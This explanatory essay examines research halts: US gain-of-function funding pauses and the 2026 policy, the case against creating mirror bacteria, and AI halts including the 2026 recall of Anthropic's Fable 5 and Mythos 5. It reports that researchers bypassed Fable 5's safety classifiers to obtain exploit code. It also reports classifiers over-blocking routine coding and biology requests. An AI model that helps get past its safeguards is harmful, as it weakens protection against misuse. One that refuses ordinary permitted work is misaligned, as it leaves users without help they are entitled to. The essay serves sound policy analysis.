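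A funding pause doesn't stop researchers who have other sources of money. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens was in the private sector. Funders also have to decide which experiments a pause covers. During the US funding pause, a US-funded project in Wuhan combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. Some critics said the pause should have covered this work, but NIH concluded that it did not meet the criteria. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, and the argument over this project helped make the technical definition of covered research a political issue.

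### The 2025 order and the rules in late 2026

A broader review policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's approach, had given it an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that it was then unclear which older rules still applied. The White House missed the deadline, and Reason (2025) reported that this also disappointed critics of gain-of-function research. The replacement came out in July 2026, almost eleven months late.

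NIH had to choose which projects to suspend. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed those that might fall under the order, then removed the ones they judged safe. NIH's leadership called that judgement inappropriate and ordered them to submit the full list, according to a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. By July 2025 NIH had suspended more than 40 awards and flagged another 172. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among those suspended.

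Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so experts do not normally consider it a likely source of a sudden pandemic. NIH also halted some studies of antibodies that did not use live pathogens, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) told NIH in a letter on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were making the country more vulnerable to infectious disease.

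Suspending every project that might be dangerous can be sensible for a few weeks while experts decide which ones are. This hold was designed for quick screening, but the independent board meant to do it did not exist, so nobody had the job of clearing projects that had been suspended unnecessarily. A year later, NIH said the 40 projects would stay suspended.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) names seven outcomes, including making a pathogen more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat. It bans federal funding for research that seeks one of these outcomes, achieves it or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that might lead to one of these outcomes can go ahead if a new board finds that it does not meet this definition. The board should normally decide within 90 days. A researcher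 whose project may meet the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaches the policy can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

Under the 1976 guidelines, NIH asked how much containment an experiment needed, whereas the new policy bars funding for the prohibited category in any laboratory. A researcher's safety plan has to show how the project will avoid such work, so better containment cannot make that work eligible. The rule is reasonable if an escape could start a pandemic and no laboratory is secure enough. It is much less suitable for a pathogen that spreads slowly and responds to treatment, although the policy leaves some room to argue that the harm to society would not be serious enough for the ban to apply.

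In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of ASM said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, who supports stricter control, as saying the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that researchers often do an experiment because they cannot predict its result.

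The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the board and 120 days to issue guidance to institutions. It gave institutions 180 days, ending in January 2027, to form their own review committees. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the guidance and the review system are in place. The ban does not cover privately funded research, though institutions with federal life sciences money must report any such work each year. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the older guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards and relax the requirements for low-risk research.

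### Why one escaped mirror bacterium might be enough

The newest halt concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, while mirror bacteria would use the opposite form of each.

In 2019, the US National Science Foundation gave two awards worth nearly $4 million for work towards mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. The idea appealed partly because it seemed safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes the early hope that mirror organisms would be isolated from the rest of life, so that researchers could experiment with them freely.

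In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that this separation could make mirror bacteria dangerous. Kate Adamala had herself worked towards a mirror cell and given it up. Scientific American reported in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that the group recommended nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

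Cooper and Sweere (2026) explain the reasoning in *Microbial Primer*. Vaughn Cooper was one of the original group. A mirror bacterium could not digest most of the sugars around it, but some nutrients have no handedness, and ordinary *E. coli* can live on several of them at very low concentrations. The mirror bacterium would probably grow slowly, but it would also have few enemies. The viruses that kill most bacteria rely on the cell they infect to read their genes, which a mirror cell could not do, and the microbes that eat bacteria could not digest it properly.

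Escaped mirror bacteria would spread only if they divided faster than they died, and nobody has measured either rate. In an invented example, if each bacterium in a pond divided at a rate of 0.2 a day and died at a rate of 0.1, the population would double about once a week. A single cell would have a 50% chance (0.1/0.2) of leaving no lasting descendants, but the chance that ten cells all left none would be about one in 1,000. If the death rate were 0.25 instead, every escaped population would eventually die out.

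In people and animals, the immune system first recognises bacteria by the shape of their molecules and would probably miss many mirror bacteria. That first response also helps trigger antibody production. Cooper and Sweere compare this immune failure with rare inherited disorders that disable one part of the system and kill 40% or more of patients despite treatment. A mirror bacterium could do harm without toxins by multiplying unchecked. Some existing antibiotics should still work, but they normally rely on the immune system to clear the remaining bacteria, and it would be impossible to treat every lake and field.

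Researchers could make mirror bacteria depend on an artificial nutrient, much as the 1976 guidelines relied on weakened *E. coli*. This should help with accidents, but someone could later remove the dependence, or build a version without it once the method was known. Cooper and Sweere cite a count of roughly 70 human-caused exposures to high-risk pathogens worldwide between 1975 and 2016, most accidental but some deliberate. Health services can cope with a rare escape of most pathogens, but if a mirror bacterium escaped and took hold, the damage might be irreversible.

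### Objections to the mirror-life halt

Supporters of this argument accept that parts of it remain uncertain. Unfamiliar molecules in soil or water might poison a mirror bacterium. Some immune defences do not depend on handedness and might control an infection better than expected. The first mirror cells would also probably be too fragile to live outside a laboratory, although Cooper and Sweere think making them hardier would be easier than creating the first ones.

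Huxiu reports that some scientists consider a ban premature, and *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* argues that discussion has focused too much on the dangers and too little on the opportunities. Mirror molecules break down slowly in the body, which could make them good drugs, and they cannot reproduce. But some of the tools for making them, such as a mirror version of the ribosome, which builds proteins, would also be steps towards a living cell. A halt limited to complete organisms would have almost no downside today, while one that covered these tools could delay useful medicines.

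The demand for evidence of safety may also be hard to meet, because nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one. Biologists in the 1970s could run their worst-case experiments in a sealed laboratory, but researchers studying mirror life have to work indirectly, for example by growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients or exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. If those tests showed that mirror bacteria would starve or that immune cells could destroy them, the case for a halt would weaken considerably. Some doubt would remain, because separate tests can't fully show how a whole organism would behave or evolve.

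### Acting before the capability exists

Some scientists told the Congressional Research Service that the ability to build a mirror bacterium was more than ten years away. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports that a speaker at a Japanese symposium estimated 10 to 30 years. The researchers behind the 2024 warning do not believe that anyone is now trying to build one, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

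The warning gained institutional support in 2025 and 2026. Researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement, quoted by Think Global Health, that mirror life should not be created unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for international guardrails well before anyone can create it. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop on the science. The workshop's organisers also asked how to govern the technical milestones leading to mirror life.

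The first binding measure against creating mirror organisms was a footnote in the US government's July 2026 policy. It counted their creation as a way of making a biological agent more harmful, which put it under the funding ban. Huxiu reports that no government had passed a law against creating them by then, so a private laboratory in the United States could still legally try to do so.

An early halt is more practical because no company depends on mirror bacteria for income, no researcher has to abandon a nearly finished experiment, and, unlike with H5N1, there is no published recipe to take back. But the halt has to last for decades and hold in every country with the necessary skills. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that secrecy would not work, because the materials and expertise are already widespread, and that an agreement among allies alone might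 provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. RAND therefore wants the United States to start by working with China. The 2026 policy bars federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, including China, so the two governments would have to cooperate mostly by means other than US-funded research there.

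## Halts of AI development and deployment

Biologists could pause whole lines of research because most laboratories relied on a few public funders. AI companies compete for money from investors and customers, so no single funder can stop the field. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their launch, and in August OpenAI paused some of its own work on Astra. By then Anthropic had given up a 2023 promise to pause, because it no longer thought one company should stop while its rivals carried on.

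### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 as one model with two levels of safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive security work. Fable 5 had more, and *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) described it as the first widespread release from the more powerful Mythos class.

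Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations for dangerous hacking requests and block them. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew this and was working to improve the safeguards after launch.

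ForkLog quoted Anthropic as saying that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Even at that rate, nearly everyone they interrupt may be innocent. If one session in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and the classifiers catch every attack but trigger in 5% of all sessions, only one interrupted session in 500 is an attack (0.0001/0.05).

On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed online, so customers could keep working with a weaker tool.

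Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that officials feared hostile actors could bypass the models' safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed them. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws for the researchers and had written code showing how to exploit one of them.

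Anthropic disputed how serious this was. It found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also distinguished a narrow bypass, which unlocks one kind of answer, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal bypass.

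If those tests were sound, the recall did little to reduce the danger from the reported finding, because an attacker could have used another model. The government still had some reason for concern, because someone had found a gap soon after the launch and there might be others. Only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release in April, and Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find a universal bypass eventually.

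But a ban on foreign nationals addressed that concern poorly. An American could have used the same bypass, and if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Fable 5 would have stayed online for millions of people with its safeguards unchanged. The order also cut off vetted defenders' access to Mythos 5, although the reported gap was in Fable 5's safeguards.

### The legal questions

The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concluded that the most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department fairly often sends such letters to American exporters of chips and chip-making equipment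 about particular customers in China, but it had never before used the power against every foreigner. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

The government also did not explain why it had singled out Anthropic. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after Anthropic sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quoted Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of concern about national security. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a weapon so often that the government came to believe it. Outsiders could not judge between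 these explanations without seeing the order or the evidence behind it.

A secret order also prevents other developers from preparing, since they cannot tell what kind of flaw would lead to a recall. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop essentially all new releases, because every company's safeguards have some gap. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process under a specific law.

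### How access returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. Bove put the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day, 19 days after the order.

Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Another part of the department had treated the safeguards as grounds for a recall.

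The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and passed them to Opus 4.8. Some users complained that Fable 5 now refused basic questions in biology as well, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic promised to reduce these false alarms but did not say how many there were. The recall therefore continued to affect customers after their 19 days without access. If the original finding was as minor as Anthropic said, the added blocking prevented very little harm.

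People at least used the halt to test the product. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that more of this testing could happen before a launch.

It also began drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how severe a bypass is. The draft has four criteria: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. A regulator could use such a scale to announce in advance what score would justify a recall. But the companies drafting the scale would face those recalls, so someone else should set that score.

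### The request to OpenAI

In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

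This gained time with much less disruption than the order to Anthropic, which came after Fable 5 was already available to hundreds of millions of people. No customer lost a tool they were already using, selected partners could still work with the model, and the public got access in July.

It is less clear how voluntary OpenAI's agreement was. Axios called the government's action a request, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* called the preview "government-mandated". OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic recall, but seeing a rival lose its newest product gave it a strong reason to agree.

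### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to halt its own work under certain conditions, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level paired dangerous abilities with the safeguards they would require. A model would reach level 3, for example, if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help.

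Anthropic's policy committed it to pause training or delay release if its ability to build more capable models outran its ability to provide the matching safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. The 2023 text also stated that a catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models would not be acceptable just because other companies' models posed one.

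The promise always had an exception. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. The second version, in October 2024, broadened the exception so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

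On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the promise. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests in biology, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial with people might have helped, but by the time such a trial ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic therefore had little evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act.

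The higher levels might also have required safeguards that no company could build alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept the existing safeguards and added regular public reports on risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, still contains two promises to delay. Both concern models that could replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

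- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good.

Companies keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic may rarely have evidence good enough to trigger either promise. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision entirely to the company.

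### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that the old promise had begun to distort Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop, so staff were under pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He did not think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself. He also argued that a company pausing on ambiguous evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm, and that fixed promises are hard to get right when the technology changes so quickly.

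The pressure Karnofsky described is a problem whenever a company grades its own models and a high grade would hurt the company. One solution is to remove the consequences of a high grade. Another is to have an outside body do the grading, which would have let Anthropic keep its promise. Outside grading would not have addressed Karnofsky's other objection, that it would be a mistake for one company to pause alone even if the grade were right.

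Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better for the company to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it would not follow. They still saw a loss, because a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, whereas a report that admits to unacceptable risk while defending a release would attract much less attention. They added that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also argued that if the real obstacle is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

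Critics were angrier about how Anthropic had described the promise. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on. He quoted a comment in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, recalled employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound Anthropic.

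Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so its text permitted the change. That does not answer the complaint that staff encouraged people to treat the promise as firm. Habryka thought that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking its word.

Mowshowitz also identified a substantive change in the third version, which allows Anthropic to be the first to cross a threshold. The second version allowed it to cross only after a rival had, and only if its own model added little further risk.

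### Why rivals race

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace of development, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Suppose two companies are competing for a prize worth 100. They split it if both pause or both race, and a company that races alone takes all of it. Each company would lose 500 in a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if both pause to work on safety, 8% if only one pauses, and 10% if neither does.

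| | Value of pausing | Value of racing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rival pauses | 40 | 60 |
| Rival races | −40 | 0 |

Each of the two companies does better by racing, whatever its rival does. A company that pauses alone gives up the prize and lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 10% to 8%. Both therefore race and each gets a payoff of 0, although each would get 40 if both paused. A penalty of more than 40 for racing would make pausing the better choice in every case.

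Companies have a reason to agree to a joint pause only if they believe in the danger. If both thought a catastrophe was impossible, they would value pausing together and racing together equally, at 50, and even a small loss from delay would deter them. Karnofsky doubted that the real competition was a dilemma of this kind, because he thought some companies would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. Such companies would still respond to an enforced penalty, but not to an appeal to shared interest.

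### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers who cared only about the public good could release something they should have held back. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem as the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take an action alone, and each judges its value with some error, the action happens if even one of them is too optimistic. The more people there are, the more likely this becomes.

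Suppose a release would do 10 units of net harm. Developers estimate its value independently, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Each developer releases if its estimate is above zero. A single developer would release 16% of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one releases is 58% (1 − 0.84⁵), and with ten it is 82%.

The table gives the results for five developers under different rules and for a release that would do 10 units of good.

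| Who decides | Chance that the harmful release happens | Chance that the beneficial release happens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any one developer can release | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| At least three must agree | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

The last row applies the curse to halts. If any one of the five can stop a release for everyone, the most pessimistic decides, and a beneficial release is blocked 58% of the time. A government that can switch off a model for users everywhere may have this power, as the US government did in June. One country could also block a gene drive that would cross its border, if its neighbours agreed to respect its objection. A company that pauses only its own work does not have this power, because the others can go ahead.

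The unilateralist's curse does the most harm when nobody can reverse the mistake, as when one developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model. A government can lift a mistaken halt, as one did with Fable 5 after 18 days. This is a reason to let a single cautious authority impose a short halt, provided it must justify any extension, but to require wider agreement before an irreversible release.

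Developers can reduce the curse without a vote by setting themselves a stricter threshold for release. In the example, if each of the five released only when its own estimate was above about 8, the chance of a harmful release would fall back to 16%. A developer should also ask why its rivals have held back a similar model, since their restraint may be evidence of danger. Competition encourages the opposite response, because a company may get ahead by releasing while its rivals hold back.

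The calculation assumes that the developers' errors are independent. If all five relied on the same flawed test, they would tend to make the same mistake, and a vote would help much less. They may also share a bias toward release because each of them profits from it.

### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training any model stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for six months or longer. The letter said the pause should be verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company that July. No leading company announced a pause.

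"Pause Giant AI Experiments" was early as a warning of immediate danger, since no catastrophe followed from the models that companies released over the next six months. But the pause was also meant to allow time to develop shared safety rules, which companies were still debating in late 2026. The letter correctly identified the conditions for a pause that would hold, but nobody had the means to verify one or the authority to enforce it. Anthropic's policy, published six months later, made pausing depend on a condition instead of setting a fixed period, but this commitment did not survive competition either.

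People who worry about AI now disagree about whether to revive the idea. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher known as davidad, who thought that in 2024 voluntary slowdowns had been plausible first steps towards an international agreement, but that they no longer were and racing had become the right choice. Habryka wanted Anthropic to stop scaling up its models and campaign for a pause.

### Who could enforce a pause

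The US order of 2 June 2026 let the government test new models, but only if their developers agreed. Axios reported that disputes over how restrictive and how mandatory the tests should be had delayed the order for weeks. Ten days after signing it, the administration turned to export controls instead. Export controls are a forceful way to stop a release, but because they govern who may receive a technology, they are badly suited to stopping an American company from training a model with American staff.

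The accord that leading companies signed with President Trump on 29 September is also voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six of them had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The auditors cannot order a pause, though they could make one easier to verify.

The European Union has stronger legal powers. As The Next Web reported in August 2026, the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that depends on European customers would take that threat seriously, but might not if it expected to gain more from racing than it would lose in fines and European sales. It is also unclear how far these powers apply to development, because some lawyers argue that the law's research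 exemption covers testing inside a laboratory.

None of these measures alone would bind a Chinese developer that trained a model at home and published its weights. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that when Washington restricts access to the best models, other countries have a strong incentive to build their own. Stopping foreigners from using an American model may therefore lead to more developers who would later have to agree to a pause.

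### Limits on how capable AI becomes

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies together set limits on how far superintelligent AI may surpass people. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for the limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they reasoned that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

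Such limits need a common measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n words that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct next word (in practice, a fragment of a word) a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. Pachocki judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage.

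Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considered perplexity an excellent research tool but a weak basis for a limit, because it leaves out much of what makes models capable, including everything they learn from reinforcement learning, and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

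Ivanov estimated the size of that gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of ability rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (margin of error 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, and two years under the cap would yield about one year's worth of improvement. The effect could be smaller, since companies would move money and staff into kinds of training the cap did not cover.

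A cap could still buy time alongside limits on what models can do. But each company would have to calculate perplexity on the same text and keep that text out of its training data, because models are unusually good at predicting passages they were trained on. An outside body could keep the text secret and run the test, but it would also need a way to detect models that companies had trained without declaring them.
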